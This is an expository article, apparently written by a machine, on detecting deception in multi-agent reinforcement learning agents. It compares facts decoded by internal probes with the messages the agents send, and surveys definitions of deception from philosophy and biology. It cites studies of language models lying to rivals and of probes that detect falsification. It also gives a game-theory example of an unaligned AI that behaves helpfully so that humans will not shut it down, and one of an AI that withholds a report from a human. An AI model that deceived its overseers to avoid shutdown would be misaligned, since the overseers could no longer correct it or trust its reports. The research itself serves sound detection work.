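# Comparing what multi-agent AI agents know with what they signal: internal probes as evidence of deception

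## Private observations, messages and probes

In a multi-agent system, several agents, such as warehouse robots or players in a computer game, act in a shared environment. Usually no agent sees everything. One agent may have private information, such as where an object is or which side another player is on, and can send the others a message about it. That message may be accurate, mistaken or deceptive, and a mistake and a deception can look the same from the outside. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also record its internal activations, train a small classifier (a "probe") to decode the private information from them, and compare the result with what the agent signalled.

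### The game

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, define it for N agents by these parts:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- for each agent i, an observation function o_i: S → O_i, which returns what agent i sees of the state;
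- for each agent, a set of actions A_i;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and everyone's actions and produces the next state;
- for each agent, its own reward function r_i.

Training pushes agent i towards a high expected return, R_i = Σ_t γ^t r_i^t, where the discount factor γ gives earlier rewards more weight. The formal model doesn't need a separate component for messages, because a message is an action that affects what another agent observes.

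Each agent has its own reward function, so the agents' interests can coincide or conflict. In one task that Lowe and colleagues built, a speaker sees the colour of a target landmark, and a listener who does not know the target has to go to it. In another, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and an adversary does not. The cooperating agents learned to stand on both landmarks, so the adversary could not tell which was the target. They misled it through their positions, without sending any symbols.

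In a smaller game, a resource is equally likely to be at site A or site B. A scout sees where it is and sends one of two symbols, X or Y, to a receiver, who sees only the symbol and walks to one of the sites. The receiver earns 1 if the resource is there. In the cooperative version, the scout also earns 1 when the receiver finds the resource. In the competitive version, the scout earns 1 when the receiver goes to the empty site, since that leaves the resource for the scout.

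In some games between these extremes, interests partly overlap. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) reports on a trained sender whose preference shifts gradually towards diamonds while the receiver still prefers apples. The sender typically recommended whatever suited itself when the receiver could see little, but its recommendations were closer to the receiver's interests when the receiver saw more, presumably because a better-informed receiver can ignore bad advice.

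### How reward shapes a policy

An agent's policy is a function that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each possible action. Here, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights. The agents play many episodes, and after each batch, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable and the others less probable. The weights move in the direction E[Q · ∇ log π(a | o)], where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and Q is the expected return after that action.

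At first, the cooperative scout sends X and Y at random and the receiver walks at random. In some episode, the scout sees A and sends X, and the receiver happens to go to A. Both earn reward, so the update makes the scout a little more likely to send X after seeing A and the receiver a little more likely to go to A after hearing X. Over thousands of episodes, a code can settle. The opposite code could have settled just as easily, because the symbols in such simulations start with no meaning, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) stress in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. In the competitive version, the same rule strengthens whichever symbols sent the receiver to the wrong place. Neither version's objective has a term for honesty or for keeping the fact in memory, so each develops only to the extent that reward happens to depend on it.

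A well-informed agent may send an uninformative message simply because it failed to learn a code. In the landmark task of Lowe and colleagues, the speaker could always see the target colour, and neither agent had anything to gain from misleading the other. Yet when the agents were trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm, the speaker repeated the same utterance whatever the target was. The listener moved to the middle of the landmarks and came close enough to the target in 32.0% of cases. This rose to 84.0% with a training method in which each agent's learning signal took account of every agent's observations and actions.

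### How a policy carries the past forward

A scout that signals as soon as it sees the site needs no memory. If it sees the site at the first step and signals five steps later, the network has to retain that information in between, and recurrent networks and transformers do this differently.

A recurrent policy keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state h, and updates it at every step by h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1)), where x_t holds the new observation and any incoming message. The common choices for f are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). Both contain learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old hidden state is kept and how much new input replaces it. The agents in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have a typical layout. One GRU hidden state summarises the agent's history,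 one output layer uses it to compute the value of each action (including whether to transmit), and another uses it to compute the content of the message. Everything that affects the message passes through the hidden state, so it is the natural place to look for the private fact.

Ideally the vector would contain the agent's belief state, the probability distribution over hidden facts given everything it has observed. A scout that has seen A would assign it probability 1, while a receiver that has heard nothing would assign probability 1/2 to each of the two possibilities. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that even a purely linear recurrent memory can reproduce this distribution as logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) when the hidden state of the world changes deterministically.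 They constructed that memory by hand, so the proof shows what such a network can hold, and experiments are needed to find out whether training on reward produces it.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no running summary. It takes in the whole history as a sequence of tokens, and every position in the sequence has its own vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this vector as a "residual stream" to which each layer adds its output:

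h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention term is added. Attention moves and combines information across positions, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. Attention can therefore carry the observation of site A, recorded at an early position, to the later position where the model produces its message. So for a transformer, "the hidden state" means the state at a chosen layer and position, and the choice can matter a lot.

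### Training and scoring a linear probe

Linear probes come from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points: they take readings and leave the network as it was. For a fact with several possible values the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), with W and b the only things it learns. For a fact with two values, such as the scout's site, this comes down to logistic regression:

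P(site = A | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weight vector w defines a direction in activation space. The further h lies along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to A.

1. Freeze the trained scout and run it for some hundreds or thousands of fresh episodes.
2. In each episode, just before the scout picks its symbol, record h together with the true site, which the simulator knows.
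3. On about 70% of the episodes, fit w and b so that the predicted probabilities match the true sites as closely as possible.
4. Apply the fitted probe to the remaining episodes and count how often it is right.
5. Compare that with what a guesser would score without looking at h.

Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Each episode should go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set, because neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other and would leak answers between the sets. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, splits the data this way and adjusts accuracy for the majority baseline using recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most common value. If the two sites are equally likely, 90% accuracy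 gives a recovery of 0.8. If the resource is at A four times out of five, the same accuracy gives a recovery of 0.5.

Random guessing is the easiest baseline for a probe to beat. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high score can therefore reflect the input more than anything the agent learned, so it helps to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the agent.

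Instead of accuracy, many studies report AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three episodes with the resource at A get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three with it at B get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The A episode scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe classifies only four of the six episodes correctly. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the cut-off. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost exactly backwards, so the scores are still informative.

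*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports such a backwards result in a game very like the scout's. Language models were given a secret bit and a user who claimed to be an ally or a rival, and reward favoured telling the ally the bit and the rival its opposite. One trained model, Gemma-2-9B, answered falsely in every rival trial. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on ally trials, scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, while one fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The true bit and the answer the task calls for are always equal on ally trials, so a probe fitted only on those trials could have learned to track either one. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit outright, it may have picked up a leftover copy of the input. But in another Gemma-2-9B set-up, where the model had to infer the bit, probes stayed at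 chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. For the scout, a probe fitted only on cooperative episodes might likewise track the outgoing symbol, and its output would then agree with every message, including the false ones.

### Three things to compare

The comparison is between the true private fact, the fact a probe decodes from the sender's hidden state, and the receiver's interpretation of the message.

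| Decoded from the scout | Receiver's reading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The scout registered the fact and passed it on |
| A | B | Mismatch: the scout's hidden state carries A and the receiver infers B |
| B | B | No mismatch: the scout (or the probe) has the fact wrong, and the receiver shares the error |
| B | A | Mismatch, although the receiver ends up right |

The receiver infers B in both middle rows, so an experimenter who checked only the message against the truth could not tell a scout that holds A from one that has lost it. This is why the experimenter decodes a fact they already know.

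Agents do lose such facts, or never register them. Allchin's agents had to steer a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive, and earned reward only if it finished in the right one. They saw every symbol, so their observations always determined the state. In the simplest task, the state was whether the number of 1s so far was even. A GRU trained directly to predict the state did so with 100% accuracy. When a GRU was instead trained by reward with a weak algorithm (A2C), the probe read the state from it no better than chance on this task, even after five times the usual training. The scout only has to remember a fact, which is easier than computing one, but training gives it no reason to do so if its reward has never depended on the site.

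In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of GRU agents to tell each other about their private states in single tokens. Each agent saw its own state, one of three values, only at the first of ten steps. Probes recovered an agent's own state with accuracy 1.000 at every step, so the agents' memory of it was perfect. Accuracy for the partner's state started at chance (0.334) and reached 0.999 after two rounds of messages. A probe on the receiver can therefore show how it read the messages, as can the action it takes.

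The reading has to come from the receiver in question because each pair in that experiment developed its own code. A token from its training partner raised a receiver's probability of the correct state from 0.334 to 0.803, while tokens from agents trained in other runs raised it by an average of 0.001. When noise replaced some of the sender's tokens with random ones, a probe on the sender recovered the intended token every time and the transmitted token with accuracy 0.747.

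A model's output can also differ from what a probe decodes without the model misleading anyone. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) finds that, in models that answer questions about document images, probes are more accurate than the models' own answers. Definitions of deception differ on which mismatches count.

### Two kinds of probe

All of the probes above are private-information probes, whose label is a particular fact, such as the site. A deception probe has the label "deceptive" or "honest", so its output doesn't identify the fact the agent is concealing. Suppose a scout saw A and its symbol sends the receiver to B. A working deception probe would output only a high score. A working private-information probe would output A, but the experimenter would still have to find out how the receiver interpreted the message.

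Probes for the true site and probes for deception also need different training data. The simulator supplies the true site automatically, but someone has to decide which episodes count as deceptive. In the scout game, a signal is misleading when the site and the receiver's reading disagree. This is an exclusive-or, which no linear function of those two quantities can compute, so a linear deception probe can succeed only if the network also represents something else, perhaps whether the receiver is a rival. Jayabahu's Gemma model lied to every rival and to hardly any ally, which makes "this is a rival" and "this is a lie" practically the same label. A probe trained to detect either one would therefore appear to detect the other.

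*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using language-model agents under pressure, includes a probe for falsification that reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the cut-off set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The runs came from Gemini agents, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the recorded runs afterwards. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in a second model's representation of the transcript, and had no access to the hidden state of the agent that produced it.

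## When a gap between knowledge and message counts as deception

Suppose a probe decodes site A from the scout's hidden state, but the receiver goes to site B after getting the scout's symbol. These two measurements don't show why the scout sent that symbol, whether it gained from the receiver's mistake, or what the receiver would have done without the message. Definitions of deception weigh these facts differently, so the same mismatch can be deception under one definition and an accident under another.

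### Definitions that require an intention

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers find the dictionary definition, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad. In Mahon's example, Steffi mistakenly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and causes Paul to believe the same by telling him so. The main argument for requiring an intention is that it excludes honest mistakes like hers.

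Lying differs from deception. On the traditional definition, a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. It is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas deception has to succeed. Deception also doesn't require a statement, so someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. Lying fits artificial agents poorly because the liar must believe the addressee is a person, and Mahon lists robots among the addressees that don't qualify, but anything that can have beliefs can be deceived.

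In the traditional sense, the scout deceives the receiver only if it believes the truth about the site, sends its symbol in order to give the receiver a false belief about the site, and succeeds. A private-information probe provides evidence only about what the scout believes, and even then, the scout may not believe a fact that the probe can decode.

Some computer scientists have replaced these mental terms with tests of behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use three definitions from earlier work on causal games, which are games drawn as graphs of what influences what:

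- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. Were the outcome guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind switching.
- S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

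Their "war game" shows how the tests work. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a second agent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The second agent scores if it attacks a weak signaller or spares a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if it avoids attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the second agent attacks only a signaller that retreats.

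When the signaller is weak, the other agent acts as it would if it had seen a strong one, so it has a false belief. The test for intention is to fix the other agent so that it never attacks. A weak signaller now earns 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would switch to the honest policy. It was defending only to prevent the attack, which makes it deceptive.

These definitions are appealing because a program can check whether a policy meets them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that runs through every possible setting of a game, and they used it during training to reject deceptive policies. Their games last a single step, and the target's policy is fixed. Larger games would soon have too many settings to check.

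### Definitions that require a benefit

Biologists want a definition of deception that covers animals such as fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach, presumably without any intention to create a belief. One definition that leaves out intention is Bond and Robinson's (1988), which says deception is false communication that benefits the communicator. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites it in its survey of multi-agent learning. An experimenter can easily apply this definition to a trained agent by checking whether the receiver's reading was false and whether the sender earned more as a result. Taken literally, though, it also covers a single mistake that happens to benefit the sender.

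In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive, in his account, if senders use it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but argue that Skyrms defined both "misleading" and "benefits" too broadly.

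Fallis and Lewis use a shell game to argue against Skyrms's definition of a misleading signal. A ball is under one of three cups. You turn over one cup and find nothing, so the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is the wrong cup, and because its probability has risen, the evidence counts as misleading on Skyrms's definition, although you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

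The benefit condition excludes accidents. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, that benefit reinforces the signal and explains why the sender keeps using it. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis give a case where this comparison fails. In one state of the world, a sender uses three signals with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 and payoffs of 4, 0 and 12. The signal with a payoff of 4 misleads the receiver, and the sender would get 0 from a fully informed receiver. But the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, so a learning process that favours above-average signals would make the misleading signal rarer. Policy-gradient training also tends to favour actions with above-average returns, so the sensible baseline for a trained agent is its average return from the symbols it sends in the same situation.

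Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the benefit condition. On their account, a deceptive state has the function of causing a misinformative state, whoever gains or loses. An animal might protect its relatives by misleading a predator at its own expense. A trained agent could similarly mislead an opponent at a cost to itself because doing so raises its team's reward. The experimenter would have to show that training strengthened the behaviour because it misled the opponent.

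Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive by comparing the game with a second version in which the target can see the hidden fact. Roughly, there are three requirements at equilibrium:

1. The target would act differently if the sender used some worse policy, so the sender has an incentive to influence the target.
2. This incentive disappears in the version where the target sees the fact, so the influence must come from signalling the fact.
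3. The target's action in that version differs from its action in the original game.

In one example, an AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It gains 1 from helping humans if it is aligned and loses 1 if it is unaligned. It also gains 10 if a human leaves it running and loses 10 if it is shut down. It always helps, so the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down an unaligned one, so the unaligned AI has an incentive to deceive. The equivalent experiment with the scout requires no theory of what either network believes, because it only involves letting the receiver see the site and adapt, then checking whether it acts differently.

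Defining deception without intention has drawbacks. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional theories, Skyrms's in particular, wrongly classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. The functional definitions also disagree about the war game. Every signaller defends, so the other agent learns nothing from seeing one defend, and its probability for "strong" stays at 0.9. A weak signaller that defends has therefore misled nobody by Fallis and Lewis's standard, but it has an incentive to deceive by the standard of Ward and colleagues, because the other agent would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak.

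### Four cases in the scout game

A sender benefits from misleading the receiver only while the receiver keeps listening, and a receiver that met only rivals would learn to ignore the symbols (cheap-talk theory describes when this happens). A second game by Sahbane and colleagues avoids this problem. The sender usually gains when the target bets on the correct number, but with probability 0.1 it gains more if the target bets on a particular wrong one. The target therefore does best to keep trusting the sender.

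The scout game works the same way if the scout is an ally in 90% of episodes and a rival in the rest, and only the scout knows which it is. Suppose an allied scout sends X when the resource is at A and Y when it is at B, and a rival does the opposite. A receiver that follows the allies' code finds the resource 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so it has good reason to follow the code even if it knows exactly what rivals do.

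With the resource at A, there are four cases to consider:

| True site | Decoded from the scout | Receiver's reading | Case | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Honest and correct | Not about the site |
| A | B | B | Honest error | Not on the traditional definition; possibly on Bond and Robinson's, if the scout profits |
| A | A | B | Candidate deception | Depends on why the scout sent the symbol and who gained |
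| A | B | A | False representation, true message | No, because the receiver is right, though it may be a failed attempt |

The last case resembles one in Sartre's story *The Wall*, which Mahon discusses. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied, but he has not deceived anyone about where his comrade is.

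Definitions of lying disagree about the second and fourth cases, which affects how experimenters label their data. *Among Us*, a write-up of experiments in which language models play a social-deduction game, defines lying as saying something factually incorrect. An honest error is therefore a lie, and the researchers describe hallucination as lying without deception. The prisoner's statement was true, so it was not a lie under this definition. Probes trained on labels from different definitions would learn to detect different things.

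Even the second case may not be innocent. Ward and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately signals what it believes and truthful if it accurately signals the facts. They point out that a system could pass as honest by manipulating its own beliefs. If reward favours a false message, training might produce a scout that never registers the inconvenient site, so that the fact decoded from it would match its message.

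### Other explanations for a mismatch

The candidate case can arise in at least five ordinary ways.

One possible explanation for a gap other than deception is random exploration. A scout that has seen A might send X 95% of the time and Y the other 5%. The experimenter can read these probabilities from the output layer, or estimate them by replaying the same situation several hundred times. If the scout rarely sends Y, and is equally unlikely to send it as an ally or a rival, exploration is the likely explanation. A deceptive scout would favour Y when it is a rival.

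The receiver may also be ignoring the channel, perhaps going to B because B was usually right during training. Changing only the symbol will settle this. If the receiver still goes to B, the message had no effect on it. The scout needs a separate check because it may have learned no code at all, like the DDPG-trained speaker of Lowe and colleagues. If a scout always sends the same message, that message cannot be false about the target in any useful sense.

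Sometimes both agents use the channel but understand the symbols differently. In Mahon's human example, Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Wu and Xiao's swapped partners misunderstood each other in the same way. Pairing the scout with the receiver it trained with should remove a mismatch caused by different codes, but a deceptive scout would still mislead that receiver.

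The message might be about another subject. Suppose the symbol Y means to the receiver that the path is blocked, but the experimenter takes it to mean B. The experimenter can check this by holding the site constant and varying everything else the scout can see. If the symbol changes with the path and stays the same when the site changes, the experimenter has compared the decoded fact with a message about something else.

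Finally, two agents may have failed to coordinate, for instance because one has moved to a new convention and the other has not yet adopted it. In the cooperative game this lowers the reward for both, so further training should remove it. A mismatch needs a different explanation if it persists after the policies have stabilised and earns the scout more than its other symbols would.

### Deception without a mismatch

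An agent can also deceive without any mismatch between knowledge and message, most simply by saying nothing. Suppose the resource is at A four times out of five, but today it is at B. If a rival scout stays silent, the receiver walks to A, and the experimenter has no message to compare with the decoded fact. Some philosophers accept deception by omission, while others say that the silent party has merely kept someone in the dark. Fallis and Lewis would not call this silence misleading if it leaves the receiver's probabilities unchanged. But silence can also have an agreed meaning. Mahon cites a prospective juror who was convicted of perjury because the court counted his failure to raise his hand as answering "no".

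A sender can even conceal a fact it does not know. In another game by Ward and colleagues, an AI earns reward if a human does not launch a nuclear strike, and it can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. If an incoming attack is unlikely, a human without the report will not launch, so the AI withholds it. Because the human would sometimes have launched after reading the report, the AI has an incentive to deceive under their definition. A probe for the report's contents would do no better than chance, since those contents never entered the AI's hidden state. Some versions of the intentional definition also allow deception without knowledge. In one of Mahon's examples, Michael does not know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, which counts as deception if the bridge is dangerous.

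Vague messages are harder to classify. Fallis and Lewis discuss a game with three equally likely states, in which the sender uses the same signal for the first two. The receiver responds with a compromise that suits the sender. In the second state, the sender's payoff is 10 instead of the 2 it would get from a fully informed receiver, and the receiver's is 8 instead of 10. A probe might decode "second state" while the receiver infers "first or second", which is less precise but true. Skyrms counts this as deception because the signal raises the probability of the first state, which is not the actual one. Fallis and Lewis consider it only incomplete disclosure, and *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) makes the same objection to games in which every signal supposedly deceives.

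True statements can also mislead. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went out with him last night. A scout in the scout game could mislead in the same way by correctly reporting the resource at A without mentioning the trap beside it. A probe for the resource's site would match what the receiver understood from the message. Only a probe for the trap could reveal the gap, and an experimenter who had not thought of the trap would not have trained one.

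Comparing the decoded fact with the receiver's reading catches one case that comparing it with the literal message would miss. In an old joke, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim accuses him of lying, reasoning that Pavel must want him to think of Minsk. If a distrustful listener really did conclude "Minsk", Pavel's true statement would have deceived him. The literal message matches what Pavel knows, so only a comparison with the listener's reading would reveal the mismatch.

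### Evidence beyond the mismatch

To show that the receiver was misled, an experimenter needs to know what it would have inferred or done otherwise. In the mixed scout game, the receiver starts with a probability of 0.5 for each site. When a rival sees A and sends Y, the receiver's probability for A falls to 0.1, so the message is misleading by any of the standards above.

This result depends on how many scouts are rivals. If half were, Y would be equally common at both sites, and hearing it would leave the receiver at 0.5. The rival would still send the same symbol for the same reason, but the symbol would no longer make the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Real fireflies present a similar puzzle, because once males have adapted to the predators, a flash indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, asks whether the signal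 is still deceptive once the prey have "priced in" the risk. Fallis and Lewis accepted in 2019 that it is not, but their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead and deceive. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) proposes a definition of deception that explicitly includes the population in which the signalling takes place. An experimenter who reports a rate of deception should therefore also report the mix of incentives that the receiver met in training.

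To show that the sender gained, we need to compare its return from the false message with its average return from the alternatives. A rival scout clearly gains from the false message, but the gain could be a coincidence. The best evidence on this comes from changing the incentive. If the scout sends false messages because they increase its return, it should send true ones when those increase its return instead. The other explanations (random exploration, an unfamiliar code and a message about the path) don't depend on who benefits from the receiver's error.

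Rewriting the payoff table won't change the behavior of a scout whose weights are frozen, because a policy network usually has no access to its reward function. If the scout's observation includes a cue, such as whether the scout is an ally or a rival, the experimenter can switch the cue, keep the site the same and record which symbol the scout sends. Without a cue, the scout needs retraining under the new payoffs. The receiver should stay frozen during retraining, because otherwise the two agents might invent a new code.

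Reversing the incentive is more informative than removing it. If the scout gets the same reward wherever the receiver goes, training does not push it to change its messages, so a false message that began as deception could persist. After a reversal, the false message lowers the scout's reward, so a scout that used it for gain should learn to replace it. If the false message survives long retraining with enough exploration, something other than the incentive probably sustained it.

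A response to the cue can still be innocent, because Y might just mean "I am a rival". A rival would then send Y at both sites, and a receiver that took Y to mean B would be wrong only when the resource was at A. A rival that tracks the site and reverses the code instead sends Y for A and X for B, so the receiver is wrong every time. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to vary both the site and the incentive.

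An agent that changes its message in response to incentives also isn't necessarily trying to mislead the receiver. Ward and colleagues describe an AI that is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault, and that answers in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. Rewarding understandable answers would change the message, yet the AI gains nothing from the human's confusion. Under their 2022 definition, the AI still has an incentive to deceive, as a side effect of its incentive to be accurate.

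The test of intention from the war game separates the two. If the human's guess is fixed in advance, the AI still sends coordinates, so confusing the human was never its reason for sending them. The equivalent test for the scout uses a receiver that always walks to the empty site. Because neither symbol carries a penalty, a rival scout would then have no preference between X and Y. A bonus of 0.1 for the accurate symbol, given throughout, would break the tie. With a normal receiver, the rival would give up the bonus to earn 1 by misleading. With the fixed receiver, a scout that had been sending Y only to influence the receiver should, after retraining, send X and collect the bonus.

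### Can a small network intend anything?

Saying that the scout intended to deceive seems metaphorical. The scout may be a GRU with only a few thousand weights, and its training on reward did not require it to represent the receiver's beliefs or a plan to change them.

One option is to define deception without intention. Artiga and Paternotte argue that accounts of human deception need intentions to distinguish deception from error, but that requiring intentions excludes most animals. They also note that it is often hard to tell whether a primate's deceptive act was intentional. The same will be true of many neural networks, so a definition that requires intention would leave many cases undecided.

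Under a functional definition, accidents have to be excluded another way, by examining how the behaviour arose. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a strategy that includes misleading signals gives the sender an average payoff of 8.3, compared with 6 for telling the whole truth and 12 for conveying nothing. A sender that used to tell the whole truth therefore had a reason to adopt the misleading strategy, but one that used to convey nothing did not. Biologists can rarely observe this history. With a trained agent, an experimenter can save copies of the network throughout training and check whether the false message spread because it raised the sender's payoff. This makes a functional definition easier to apply to artificial agents than to the animals it was designed for.

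Sahbane and colleagues offer a different reply. They keep intention but define it by how the agent would adapt. On this definition, the size of the network doesn't matter, but it does matter whether the network adapts by itself or only through retraining. A scout that reads the ally or rival cue and changes its message has the relevant flexibility in its own weights. If the scout changes its message only after retraining, its weights lack that flexibility, and the "intention" belongs to the network and the training process together.

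Their definition also has a gap that a probe could fill. In the war game, the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its type. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes neither "I am strong" nor "I am weak". This automatically satisfies the condition that S does not believe the false proposition, even if the network discards its type as soon as it has seen it. That network behaves the same as one that stores "weak" in its hidden state and defends anyway. A private-information probe could tell them apart, although the reward in this game doesn't encourage the network to retain its type.

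## How a learned signal can be true or false

The rules of the game don't give Y any meaning, so a message is only false under a particular reading, which the experimenter has to choose. For example, allied scouts use Y for B. If the experimenter reads Y that way, a rival scout that sees A and sends Y has sent a message that is false under that reading.

### Symbols without a dictionary

The economist Joel Sobel separates lying from deception in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). In his model, some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in this set", and such a message is a lie if the state is outside that set. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie, so a scout with newly invented symbols can't lie. It can still deceive, because Sobel defines deception by how the audience interprets a message. Roughly, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver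 with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

Adding a dictionary doesn't help much when the choice of message doesn't itself affect payoffs. Sobel shows that shuffling the messages in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) produces another equilibrium with the same outcomes, as long as the receiver adjusts its interpretation to match. Allied scouts could send "the resource is at B" whenever it is at A, and their receivers could walk to A on hearing it. By Sobel's definition, these scouts would lie in every episode without ever misleading anyone.

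How often speakers use a signal in each situation doesn't determine its meaning. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a speaker who says "dog" and points to a dog four times out of five, and to a tree the fifth time. The word might mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", or it might mean "dog" and the speaker is lying a fifth of the time. A child who only counted the cases could not tell which was true.

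### Whose reading?

One option is to define a message's meaning by how the sender uses it. If a rival sends Y whenever it sees A, then Y means A and the message is true. The drawback is that a perfectly consistent sender can then never send a false message. The meaning also depends on which episodes the experimenter counts. Suppose one network plays both roles and is an ally 90% of the time. Over all its episodes, Y means B with probability 0.9, but over its episodes as a rival, Y always means A.

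We can also take a signal's meaning from how cooperative agents use it. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, whose proposal the forum post describes, take a signal's content from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Allies send Y when the resource is at B, so a rival's Y means B and is false when the resource is at A. This is also why it seems natural to speak of a firefly's "mating signal" even though predators send it too. But if every scout were a rival, there would be no cooperative use to take the meaning from.

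The cooperative agents also have to share a code, and agents trained separately usually don't, as Wu and Xiao's swapped partners showed. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained six agents to name one of three classes using five symbols. Each agent scored perfectly when playing with itself, but when paired with each other they averaged 0.39, close to the 1/3 expected from guessing. A dictionary of symbol meanings compiled from one training run may therefore be useless for another.

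Some agents don't have a fixed code. Cope and Schoots also trained agents on a channel that reshuffled the symbols every episode. At the start of an episode, the "student" could see what the "teacher" was naming, so it could work out the current code before the test. These agents scored 0.96 with unfamiliar partners. Since a symbol could stand for any class, an experimenter would have to work out its meaning separately for each episode.

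The remaining option is the actual receiver's reading, which can differ from both of the others:

| Situation, with the resource at A | Sender's usage | Allies' usage | Actual receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sends Y, and the receiver follows the allies' code | True | False | False |
| A rival sends Y, and the receiver recognises rivals and reverses their messages | True | False | True |
| A rival sends Y, and the receiver ignores all messages | True | False | No reading |
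| An ally sends X to a receiver from a population with the opposite code | True | True | False |

In the second row, the scout breaks the allies' convention without misleading anyone. In the last, an honest scout misleads a stranger.

### Signalling without listening

A symbol can depend on what the sender sees or does even if no receiver has ever used it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced separate terms for the sender's signaling and the receiver's use of the signal.

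An agent shows **positive signalling** if its messages are statistically dependent on its observations or its actions. With m̄, ō and ā for the sequences of messages, observations and actions in an episode, this means

p(m̄, ō) ≠ p(m̄) p(ō) or p(m̄, ā) ≠ p(m̄) p(ā)

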